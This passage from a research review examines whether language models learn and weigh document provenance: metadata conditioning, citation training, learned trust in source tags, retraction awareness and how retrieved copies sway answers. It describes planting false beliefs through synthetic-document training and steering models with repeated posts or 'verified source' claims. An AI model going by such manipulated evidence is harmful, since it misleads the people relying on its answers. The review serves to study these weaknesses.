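A random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" doesn't name a country, a ministry or a company, yet it helped as much as the real domain name. The model seems to benefit from learning that certain documents belong together, and it doesn't need to learn who runs the site. Better benchmark scores therefore don't show that a model has learned who issued a text. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups of documents are most useful, or may organise the text better without learning anything about its quality.

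### Later tests of metadata conditioning

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) reported a larger reduction in training data in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They put the full URL before 90 per cent of their documents and mixed in the other 10 per cent, without URLs, throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, their model matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without URLs.

But the benefit depended on the prompt. When each test question followed five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 and the standard model averaged 46.7. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The team also tried MeCo itself and found no improvement over standard training, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software.

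In the same experiments, labels for educational quality and broad topic didn't speed up training. *Beyond URLs* traces this to the labels' lack of detail. When Fan and colleagues replaced quality scores of 3, 4 or 5 with scores from 25 to 50, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard one. With more detailed topic labels, it needed 80 billion. Combining the address with the detailed quality score gave the model a faster start, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training.

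The domain name alone gave an average of 47.2, the rest of the address alone gave 46.9, and the full address gave 47.7. Because the rest of the address often summarises the page, some of the benefit may come from a preview of the content. Five extra tokens that were identical for every document, and so contained no information about its source, still raised the average from 46.7 to 47.1. The model appeared to use these tokens to track quality differences it had inferred from the text.

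At least one developer has used the method in a large released model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, describes placing the content type, language, domain and source before each training text.

### Questions whose answer depends on place

General benchmarks can't show whether a model uses provenance to choose between institutions. *MAPLE* comes closer because it uses questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" The team trained models from scratch on English-language news, either with or without the address, country and continent before each article. They asked each model 1,700 of these questions twice, with a different country and continent in the prompt each time. A model passed a question if it ranked the right answer for the given country above the other answer both times.

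| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Both kinds of model had the country in the prompt, so the difference comes from training. The difference is small, and even the best model failed on about three pairs in four. The team also counted correct answers for one country at a time. By that measure, models with labels in both the training text and the prompt scored higher than models with labels in neither, by 6.7 percentage points at the smaller size and 9.2 at the larger. Part of that gain may come from the prompt.

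Labelling articles with their web address alone gave most of the improvement in predicting news text, and adding the country or continent changed little. But models trained without any news from one continent were worse at predicting that continent's news, with or without labels. A better label would therefore not help an agency whose reports never reached the training data.

These experiments covered only English news and models with up to 3 billion parameters, but they are the most relevant results here because they show a model using provenance to choose between facts that are each correct somewhere. When commercial models gave American vaccination ages in other languages, some of those answers might have come from a model that had learned the Croatian schedule, for example, without connecting it firmly to Croatia.

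### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

Metadata conditioning can also make a model worse at inferring a text's unstated origin. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for producing sequences of symbols. Each grammar had five levels, with one of two rule sets used at each level, giving 32 combinations. The metadata included which rule set applied at one, three or all five levels.

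Half of the training sequences came with this metadata. The team then gave each model the beginnings of new sequences, without metadata, and measured how often it completed them grammatically.

| Levels stated in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
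| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed metadata failed almost completely when given only the first five symbols. They recovered when given longer beginnings, and those trained with one or three levels of metadata did slightly better than the model trained without metadata.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's task in two. To continue a text of unknown origin, a model has to work out the likely origin and then predict how a text from there would continue. If j stands for a possible origin, then

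P(continuation | beginning) = sum over all j of P(j | beginning) × P(continuation | beginning, j)

Suppose a continuation has a probability of 0.9 in official reports and 0.1 in forum posts. A model that assigns a 90 per cent probability to the text being an official report gives the continuation a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that can't distinguish the two and treats them as equally likely gives it 0.5, even if it has learned perfectly how each kind of text continues.

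Stating a text's origin in training makes it easier for the model to learn how each kind of text continues, but gives it less practice in working out the origin for itself. Probes supported this explanation. After five symbols, they could identify the grammar no better than chance from the activity of models trained with three or five levels of metadata. A longer beginning contains enough clues to make up for the lack of practice.

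*URLs Help, Topics Guide* similarly found that training with web addresses helped only when the prompt included worked examples. Gao and colleagues also included five examples in their main tests. A person who asks a chatbot how much safer the cranes are gives it little context, so the published gains may overstate the benefit for such questions. The collapse to zero probably doesn't happen with ordinary language, because the models trained with addresses did about as well as standard ones when neither had examples.

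### Naming the document behind a fact

MeCo trains a model to predict text from its web address, but not the reverse, so it doesn't teach the model to cite its sources. The model could learn how government websites are written without being able to identify which one published a figure.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, made an early attempt to teach citation directly. They created 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters in two stages:

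1. They continued its pretraining on all the documents, with the identifiers included.
2. They trained it on questions about half of the documents, with the answer and the right identifier after each question.

The test questions were about the other half of the documents, for which the model had seen no example citations. Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or end of each document, worked poorly. The team thinks the model linked the identifier to the document as a whole, whereas a question concerns a single fact.

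Two arrangements worked much better: repeating the identifier after every sentence, and putting it only at the end but training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. With repetition, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3 per cent of the questions it answered correctly. This fell to 39.8 per cent when random eight-digit numbers were used as identifiers, so meaningful identifiers were easier to learn. But repetition made the training text about 80 per cent longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

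The model also had to train on several versions of each document, with the sentences in a different order each time. When the team instead copied the facts into other documents, the model answered more questions correctly, but its citations did not improve. Similarly, thirty news items might help a model learn the 40 per cent figure without helping it learn that the figure comes from the agency's port report.

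In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved from artificial biographies to Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, and used each document's title as its identifier. Adding the title at the end of each passage hardly worked. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct.

To address this, they also trained the model on questions and answers generated from the documents. Some questions were about the contents of a named document. Others required an answer that drew on several documents and cited each one. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6 per cent for the scientific papers, but the generated text was seven times as long as the original documents.

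The team also tested how well a model could name the source of the invented documents when given different amounts of information. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice was right.

| Given to the model | Title at the end | Title at the end, more passes | Generated questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 27.0 | 74.6 | 95.2 |
| Part of the document | 5.8 | 10.6 | 72.8 |
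| Question and correct answer | 8.6 | 6.6 | 66.4 |
| Question and the model's own answer | 7.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 |

Simply repeating the documents taught the model to recognise them when given the whole text, but not to cite them when answering a question. In a separate check, the model trained on generated questions still cited the right document about 40 per cent of the time when many other titles resembled the answer more closely, so it was not just guessing from the wording.

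Larger models did better with this training, but size alone wasn't enough. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, scored 93.0 for accuracy on questions about scientific papers but zero for its citations. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the team limited its own models to the titles of real documents and couldn't do the same with GPT-4.1.

### Host and issuer

Copies make it harder for a model to learn where a text came from, because a web address identifies the site that hosts a file, which may not belong to the issuer. If the training data included addresses, the reader's re-upload of the port report would carry the address of the document-sharing site, and a model would learn to group the agency's findings with student essays and appliance manuals.

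Deduplication can also keep a complete and accurate copy under the wrong address. If three universities mirrored the agency's report and the software kept one of the four copies at random, the remaining copy would have a three in four chance of carrying a university's address. The model would then learn to attribute the agency's words to a university.

Even an address on the agency's own site can mislead. The agency might publish responses to its consultation there, including one from a crane manufacturer that opposes the new rules. Labeling text by domain name would attribute the manufacturer's objections to the agency. It also wouldn't show which figure is current, because the draft and the final report would share a domain name.

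The experiments on metadata conditioning used the web addresses recorded in the datasets, many of which presumably named a document's host rather than its issuer. Scores still improved, which makes sense if the main benefit comes from grouping similar documents, since files on a sharing site may have enough in common to form a useful group. A developer who judges the method by benchmark scores would have no reason to notice that documents are attributed to the wrong issuers.

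Copies also make it harder to define a correct citation. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates and renamed documents until every title was unique, so their models rarely had to choose between copies. For questions about a single fact, they accepted only one document as the right source, but for longer answers they accepted any document that supported the claim. A longer answer could therefore cite a news item for the 40 per cent figure and be scored as correct, even though the news item leaves out the caveat.

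A more direct test would use reports from invented agencies. A researcher could place some at the issuer's address and others on a file-sharing site, train a model on them, and ask it who issued each report and which version was in force. If its answers named the file-sharing site, or were correct only when the issuer was also the host, the model would have learned where the reports were stored rather than who issued them.

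### What the training data would need to record

To teach a model the right provenance, developers would need to keep more than an address. The record for the reader's re-upload might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Port safety agency |
| Host | Document-sharing site |
| Version | Final report, replacing the consultation draft |
| Date of publication | The date the agency issued the report |
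| Date of capture | The date the crawler collected the file |
| Extent | Pages 1 to 100 of 200 |
| Known copies | Addresses of the agency's file and any mirrors |

Both dates are necessary because a crawler may collect a superseded draft years after the final report was published. *MAPLE* suggests that publication dates could help a model with questions whose correct answer changes over time, such as who is president. A list of copies, like the one RefinedGAW keeps for German institutional PDFs, would show how widely the report had spread.

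A crawler records the host and the date of capture automatically, but someone has to work out who issued the document and which version it is. The name on the title page isn't proof, since anyone can put an agency's name on a document. A developer could compare a copy's fingerprint with that of the file on the agency's own site, which would confirm the origin of an unaltered copy but not of a truncated one. Agencies could make this easier by publishing a machine-readable list of their reports that gives each file's fingerprint, its date and the version it replaces.

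The model wouldn't need to train on every field. The results from *Beyond URLs* and the artificial grammars suggest that extra labels can be useless or even harmful. A developer could store the full record but show the model only the issuer, title and date, and omit these from some documents so that the model also learned to work without them.

How the developer splits long documents would matter too. Gao and colleagues started every window with a new document and discarded some text that didn't fit, so a report's annex could be lost. Fan and colleagues instead repeated the address at the start of every piece of a long document. If a developer repeated the issuer and title this way, the port report's annex would begin with the agency's name and the report's title. The 40 per cent figure would still be in a different window from the annex, but both windows would carry the same label.

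## Whether models can learn in training which sources to trust

Even if every training document carried its issuer's name, a model would have to learn how much weight to give each issuer. According to premise 4, models do not do this well enough to make up for the uneven copying of documents. Testing the premise requires separating trust in a source's authority from trust in its accuracy, because a source can have the final say on a question and still be wrong about the world.

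### Authority and reliability

Reliability is how often a source's statements are true, whereas authority is about which questions the source can settle. The port safety agency can settle which inspection rules it adopted and what its report concluded, but not how many crane accidents happened. An insurer with complete claims records might have a more accurate accident count, although it can't settle which rules the agency adopted.

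A single trust score for each source therefore isn't enough. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) also finds overall ratings inadequate, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. The paper describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that pairs altered answers with real news outlets of known reliability.

In the simplest case, the port agency's draft gave a figure of 25 per cent and its final report gave 40. A model that gives 25 per cent as the agency's finding is wrong, because the final report replaced the draft. But if the figure rose because the agency left out the ports with poor records, the draft would be the better guide to ports in general.

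Withdrawn pages are a harder case, as a 2025 dispute over US government websites showed. In late January, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and other health agencies took down pages to comply with an executive order on "gender ideology". A doctors' group sued (*Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*), and on 11 February a federal judge ordered the agencies to restore pages that the group's members used. The government did so, but added a notice to restored pages rejecting any content that promoted gender ideology.

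An archived copy from 2024 is good evidence of what the CDC advised in 2024. The removal is evidence that the government no longer wanted to publish that advice, but it doesn't show that the medical content was wrong. A crawler could have collected the page in December without the notice and again in March with it. The government put similar notices on many pages, so software that deletes repeated passages could remove the notices and leave the text that the government had disowned.

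An institution's account of itself may also conflict with an auditor's. Suppose the port agency says in its annual report that inspectors checked every crane, but the national audit office finds no record of a third of the inspections. The agency is the authoritative source on what it told its inspectors to do, but the auditor is probably more reliable on whether they did it, because it checked the records and had less to gain from a good result. Learning to trust official websites over others would not help a model choose between the two reports, since both are on official websites.

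### Retracted papers

A journal is the authority on whether it has retracted a paper, although a retraction doesn't make every statement in the paper false. The retraction notice is often on a separate page, and copies that people saved or posted before the retraction don't include it. A model may therefore train on several copies of a paper and never connect them with the notice.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The papers had attracted unusual attention on social media, and all three models had training data from at least nine months after the last retraction. Even so, given each paper's title and abstract and no web access, the models identified only 12 to 18 per cent of them as retracted.

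Some information about retractions had clearly reached the models. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have agreed on fewer than one. When Thelwall gave them the full text of papers still in good standing, they wrongly called them retracted in only about 0.1 per cent of usable answers. But their explanations for retractions were usually wrong. One model attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the journal's notice cited problems with the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

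The prompt may have made the models look less informed than they were, because it asked for answers based on the title and abstract. Many of the wrong answers included the explanation that the text showed no sign of a retraction. When a title began with "RETRACTED:", the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases. They could use a notice attached to the paper, but seldom recalled a retraction when the notice was missing. The study didn't test whether the models would repeat a retracted finding as fact.

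The models also could not have made up for a missing notice by judging the papers themselves. When asked to look for clear errors in ordinary published articles, they reported errors in 58 to 100 per cent of the articles, depending on the model and the journal.

### Learning to trust a tag

A model can learn to take in more from one source than from another, at least in an artificial setting. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each of 4,000 famous people a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. A short definition linked the alias to the person and began with a tag, a random string of six characters. Since the strings had no prior meaning, the model could learn what a tag indicated only from the experiment.

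The experiment had three steps:

1. The team trained the model on definitions and, as separate examples, on questions and answers that used only the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person it named. If it had the unreliable tag, they never did.
2. They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases for other people, about 320 for each tag. This stage contained no questions, so only the tag indicated whether a definition was worth believing.
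3. They asked questions about the new aliases. This time all the definitions were correct, whichever tag they had.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear across 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people. During training, the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference didn't come from learning one set of sentences better. The team calls the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

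The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The team expected this, because the task depends on facts that smaller models may not know, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, in a small model trained from scratch on a number task, and in an image classifier. It weakened when the model processed more examples before each adjustment to its weights, and almost disappeared when it processed the whole dataset at once. The model also learned less overall under those conditions, so the cause is unclear.

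One result fits poorly with the idea of learned trust. When the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags widened, but a third tag that the model had never seen before did better than the reliable one. The team has no explanation for this. When they combined the two training stages into one, the reliable tag did best. So the two-stage result on this question is better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it can learn to favour a good one.

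The team also varied how often the tags were right. The model did not distinguish between the tags when they were right half the time. When they were right 95 per cent of the time, a false definition with the reliable tag influenced its answers more than a true one with the unreliable tag. If this carried over to institutions, a model could learn the port agency's mistakes more readily because the agency was usually right.

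Newer models can also rely too heavily on a trusted mark. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models on questions in which an annotation marked one answer as correct. The more often the annotation was right in training, the more often the models followed it when it was wrong. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 81 to 87 per cent after training with an annotation that was right half the time, and 32 to 41 per cent with a more reliable one.

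Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a probe to detect, while the model was answering a question, which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probe failed when the definitions were in the usual order. The tag therefore seems to have its effect earlier, while the model is learning, and the model probably doesn't look up a definition's source when answering to decide whether to use it. If the same is true of real sources, a model could have learned more from one institution than another without being able to report that it had.

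### What makes a source look reliable

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, a source was reliable if other training text agreed with it. An earlier experiment, in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), shows more plainly how a model learns from such agreement. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions with no named source, each matching one outlet's account. The researchers then asked GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) what the other 20 chatbots did.

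| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 nearly always followed the outlet with the better record, even when that outlet was right only 75% of the time. This is impressive for a model from 2020, though the task only required it to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to act on the more reliable outlet's description, the early results were inconclusive.

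The unsourced descriptions served as the truth in this experiment. On the web, much of the text that could confirm or contradict a source is copied. If thirty sites reprint an article that misquotes the port agency's figure, a model that weights sources by how well they agree with other text would count the reprints as evidence for the article and against the agency. Copying could therefore lead the model to rely less on the agency, as well as to learn the wrong figure. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern, that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could make bad sources seem reliable.

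Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a different kind of usefulness, which was how often facts recur. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how much the models could store. One-eighth of the training text was about people whose biographies appeared 100 times each. The other seven-eighths, which they called junk, drew on 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or never. The junk cut the amount the models stored about the first group by a factor of up to 20.

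Putting the same special token before every biography in the first group reduced that loss to a factor of two. When each of these biographies appeared 300 times instead of 100, the models stored as much as they had from 100 appearances without junk. Nobody had told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest adding domain names to all training text so that models can detect which sites are rich in knowledge.

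This is good evidence that a source label can direct a model's learning, but the label did not identify truth, since the junk biographies were as accurate as the others and differed only in being rarer. The caveat in the port agency's annex is also rare, and might appear only twice in the training data. If an agency's site contains thousands of technical findings that appear nowhere else, its domain name could lead a model to learn less from the site. Later experiments that included web addresses in training found general benefits but didn't test for this risk.

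In one variation, the junk consisted of biographies of the same 1,000 people repeated many times, and it did not reduce what the models learned about the first group. Thirty copies of the port agency's summary therefore shouldn't use up the capacity a model needs to learn the caveat.

### Real institutions and written warnings

Ordinary pretraining may also teach a model which real sources to trust. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers who share features and use these groups to tell true statements from false ones. A model that trusts official reports could then also trust one from an unfamiliar agency.

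Trained models prefer some sources to others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when a prompt contains conflicting claims, models tend to prefer those from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text associate different levels of credibility with eight news outlets, partly in line with a media-rating site. These preferences presumably come from training, but *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) calls for more research into how they arise. A model that prefers government sources in a prompt may still have learned as much from a forum post as from a government document in pretraining.

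The most relevant evidence comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how firmly models believe false claims that researchers plant through further training. In most experiments, the researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. To test the effect of credibility, they rewrote the documents with well-known people and institutions, with believable invented ones, or with no affiliations. The model believed the claims about equally strongly in each case.

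Clear statements of the claim and consistency between documents had much more effect. Replacing technical language with everyday words also weakened belief on some tests, although the rewriting made the documents more generic in other ways. Krestnikov cites related work in which models faced with conflicting knowledge followed the more formal text. A formal, technical style, which anyone can imitate, may therefore influence a model more than an institution's name does.

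The researchers also began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified it as untrustworthy. Either it did not use this ability during training, or it learned the claim anyway.

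This is discouraging for institutions that rely on notices. A journal could add a retraction notice to every copy of a paper, or a ministry could mark every page of an old policy as superseded, and a model might still learn the content as true. But the experiment doesn't rule out that notices help, because it tested only whether the model believed the false claim. A model may learn both the policy and the fact that the ministry replaced it, which would let it answer correctly when someone asks about the current rules.

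One kind of framing did keep the model from believing the claim after training: an instruction in the training conversations to pretend that the claim was true. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, separately from what it normally treats as true.

The credibility test has two limits. Every document in a training set supported the same claim, so respected institutions never contradicted anonymous sources. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, which could hide a small effect of credibility at 40,000. Still, if pretraining had taught the model to learn much more readily from respected institutions, some difference should have appeared.

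### Premise 4 in training

Together, these experiments support a limited version of premise 4. A model can learn to weight sources differently, but the clearest demonstrations used marks that were always present, never changed and appeared next to the statement. Word order also mattered in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition.

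The port agency's documents don't meet these conditions, because clean-up can remove the agency's name from most pages and copies carry the addresses of other sites. A model can't learn to trust an issuer from copies that don't identify it. If a copy names the wrong source, the model may learn to trust or distrust that source instead.

None of the experiments tested authority. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, an earlier version of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' paper, lists "text from authoritative sources" among the kinds of text that a model might absorb more readily. But the experiments tested only reliability, by varying whether the definitions agreed with later answers. Each tag's reliability was the same on every subject, whereas an agency has the final say on its own rules but can be wrong about their effects.

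Researchers have also done little to test whether models can prefer a current version to an old one. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for judging sources, leaves the problem of outdated information to future work. Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), offers a possible starting point. It reports that probes could detect with about 90 per cent accuracy whether a model had learned a fact early or late in a series of training stages, and that further training could teach models to report the stage themselves. A developer who arranged documents by publication date might use this to help a model favour the final port report over the draft. In ordinary pretraining, however, developers usually shuffle the documents, so the order in which a model reads two versions doesn't show which one is current.

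Researchers could test whether a model learns which sources to trust by inventing an agency and an auditor. In the training text, the agency would always be right about its own rules but often wrong about accidents, while the auditor would be right about accidents but often wrong about the rules. The researchers would then train the model on new, conflicting statements from both and ask about each subject without naming a source. If the model followed the agency on rules and the auditor on accidents, it would have learned to trust each source on the subject it usually gets right. Repeating the test with the source labels removed from some documents, or replaced with the address of a file-sharing site, would show how much of this the model still learns when copies lose their original labels.

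## How models judge copies they retrieve when answering

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, and the software puts excerpts from the pages it finds into the model's prompt. This could correct much of what training got wrong. A search can find the port agency's own PDF even if no training dataset includes it, and the excerpts often come with a web address or a date, which most training text lacks. But a search also finds copies, and the model has to decide how much weight to give each one.

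### Named sources and repeated text

Schuster and colleagues studied this decision with 13 open models of between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They wrote 7,440 conflicts, each made of two tables about the same fictional subject, such as a person, organisation or building. The tables differed in one value, such as the location of an organisation's headquarters, and the model had to choose between the two. Since the subjects were fictional, the model couldn't rely on facts from its training.

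The team first recorded the model's probabilities with no sources named. They then put an invented source above each table and measured the change:

source preference = P(value A, sources named) − P(value A, no sources named)

If a model gives a value a probability of 50 per cent without sources, and 62 per cent when a government agency backs it and a private person backs the competing value, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The team averaged this preference over all the conflicts. They showed the tables in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

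All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven of them ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The government sources were agencies suited to the subject, such as a civil registry for facts about a person, so the result may partly reflect those agencies' authority on the subject and not just general trust in governments.

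Repeating the social media text overturned this ranking. The team compared one government table with a social media user's table, then varied how often the social media text appeared and how many users it named. The figures are the average changes, in points, from the original comparison.

| | Text appears once | Text appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One social media user | 0 (original comparison) | 30.0 |
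| Two social media users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Whenever the social media text appeared twice, all the models favored it over the government's. The second copy shifted their preference by 30 points, even though it came from the same user and so added no new source. Naming a second user above a single copy did add a source, but it shifted their preference by only 6 points, and they still favored the government's text. If the models were counting sources, the second user should have had the larger effect. The comparison is imperfect because a model might overlook a second name in a heading more easily than a second table, but that seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

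Giving the models an option to decline rarely solved the problem. When the team repeated the comparison of source types with "Can't be answered" as a third choice, seven of the 13 models gave that choice a probability below 4 per cent, although nothing in the prompt settled the question.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training. They kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and trained a second copy on pairs of prompts, one showing each table once and the other repeating one of the tables. The training penalised the second copy if its answer to either prompt differed from the frozen copy's answer to the prompt without repetition.

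When the other table came from a government, this training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, cut the effect of repeating unsourced text from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2 per cent. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government table. The effect of repeating a social media user's table fell by 78.3 per cent. The team had trained the model only on newspapers and private individuals, so what it learned carried over to kinds of source it had not seen.

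The trained model also gave less weight to identical tables from two different users. This is an improvement for reposts, but two registries that each checked the facts could also publish identical values, and a model trained this way might discount the second.

The models had to choose between short English tables without step-by-step reasoning, and the team tried the remedy on only one small model. They also note that the two values were always equally plausible, whereas false claims on the web are often less plausible than true ones.

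Real copies are also often reworded. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested reworded copies with yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. It gave four models either different web documents that contradicted their initial answer or several rewordings of one such document.

| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after rewordings of one document |
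|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The comparison may favour rewordings over different documents, because the average question had fewer than five real documents on each side, while a program can reword one document any number of times. With only one or two documents, different documents influenced Llama more than rewordings did. The advantage of rewordings also shrank when the prompt already contained evidence for both sides, and in that case different documents again had more influence on Llama. Naphade therefore recommends removing duplicates and searching for pages that disagree.

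### Deference to a claimed authority

Paying more attention to authority would also cause problems, because false claims of authority can mislead models. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions and then added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. For every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers the model had got right without it.

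The note included neither the source's name nor the verifier's, and anyone can write such a sentence on a web page. In all five open models, the word "verified" had the most effect and a tentative suggestion of the same wrong answer had the least. In most of them, a user's claim to be an expert was less persuasive than the "verified source".

Deference to sources and deference to users also seem to be partly separate inside the models. Kumar and Chopra identified one pattern of internal activity that went with the source's note and another that went with the user's claim. In the open model Qwen3.5, suppressing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Suppressing the user pattern reduced agreement with a wrong user more than with a wrong source. Developers who train a model not to flatter its users may therefore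 leave its trust in documents almost unchanged.

This result and the finding that two social media posts outweigh a government source come from different kinds of prompt. The trivia prompts contained a single, uncontradicted claim, while Schuster and colleagues always supplied a rival text. The results seem to conflict, but both fit a model that readily accepts what is in its prompt. If so, a claim of authority has the most effect when no other text contradicts it, and when two texts disagree, repetition can decide which one the model accepts. No experiment has yet tested a "verified" label against several copies of a contrary claim.

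### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Models can often identify the better source and still use the worse one. *The SMeL Test* (2025) measured this with documents about invented US agencies, crimes and natural disasters, written in the style of real publications. In one example, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a piece of fan fiction recalls it as $9.5 billion. Every prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

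In the first of three tasks, only an unreliable document contained the answer, so the model should have declined to answer. In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one disagreed. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction. The rates for the last two tasks are averages over three reliable publications.

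| Model | Only fan fiction available | Fan fiction contradicts a reliable source | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 26.3% | 39.0% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 3.9% | 37.9% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 4.7% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 10.7% | 13.8% |

The last three models reason at length before they answer, and they handled direct contradictions much better than GPT-4o. So a search that finds the official document can make a large difference, but when it finds only a bad source, most models repeat that source's claims. Summaries were harder because the two documents supplied different facts without contradicting each other, so the models had no conflict to resolve. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that one document was fan fiction and should be used with caution, but its summary still included a grant programme found only in that document.

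Models are even worse at distinguishing one news outlet from another. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran about 670,000 trials of their Learn2Discern benchmark on 13 models. They asked a model for a number, such as a country's pupil-teacher ratio in a given year, then told it that a certain news site gave a different number and asked again. If models weigh their sources, they should change their answers more when the site is reliable.

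The models barely took a site's reliability into account when they changed their answers. The correlation between reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Given two sites, a model changed its answer more for the more reliable one 51 or 52 per cent of the time. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though that effect was also small. Newer and larger models were better at judging whether a number was plausible, but no better at judging its source.

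This is compatible with the ranking of governments above social media users, because Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of source, while all the sites in this benchmark were news outlets. A model may generally rank a ministry above an anonymous account without being able to distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one.

Part of the problem is that models don't apply the judgements they can make. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each site before answering, the ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the reference scores. Yet the correlation between the size of the change and true reliability rose only to 0.09. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the models often disregarded even those.

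In the same study, models used outside information best on subjects where their first answers were already accurate. They were also far more accurate about the mostly rich countries of the OECD than about other countries. This is a correlation, and the subjects where models did worse may have been harder for other reasons, but it suggests that search helps least with institutions that models learned little about in training.

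### Tracing several pages to one origin

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models five pages about a fictional claim, with links showing which pages relied on which. None of the experiments above gave models this information. In one case, every page says that the town of Veramoor was founded in 1204, and all rely on an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the post.

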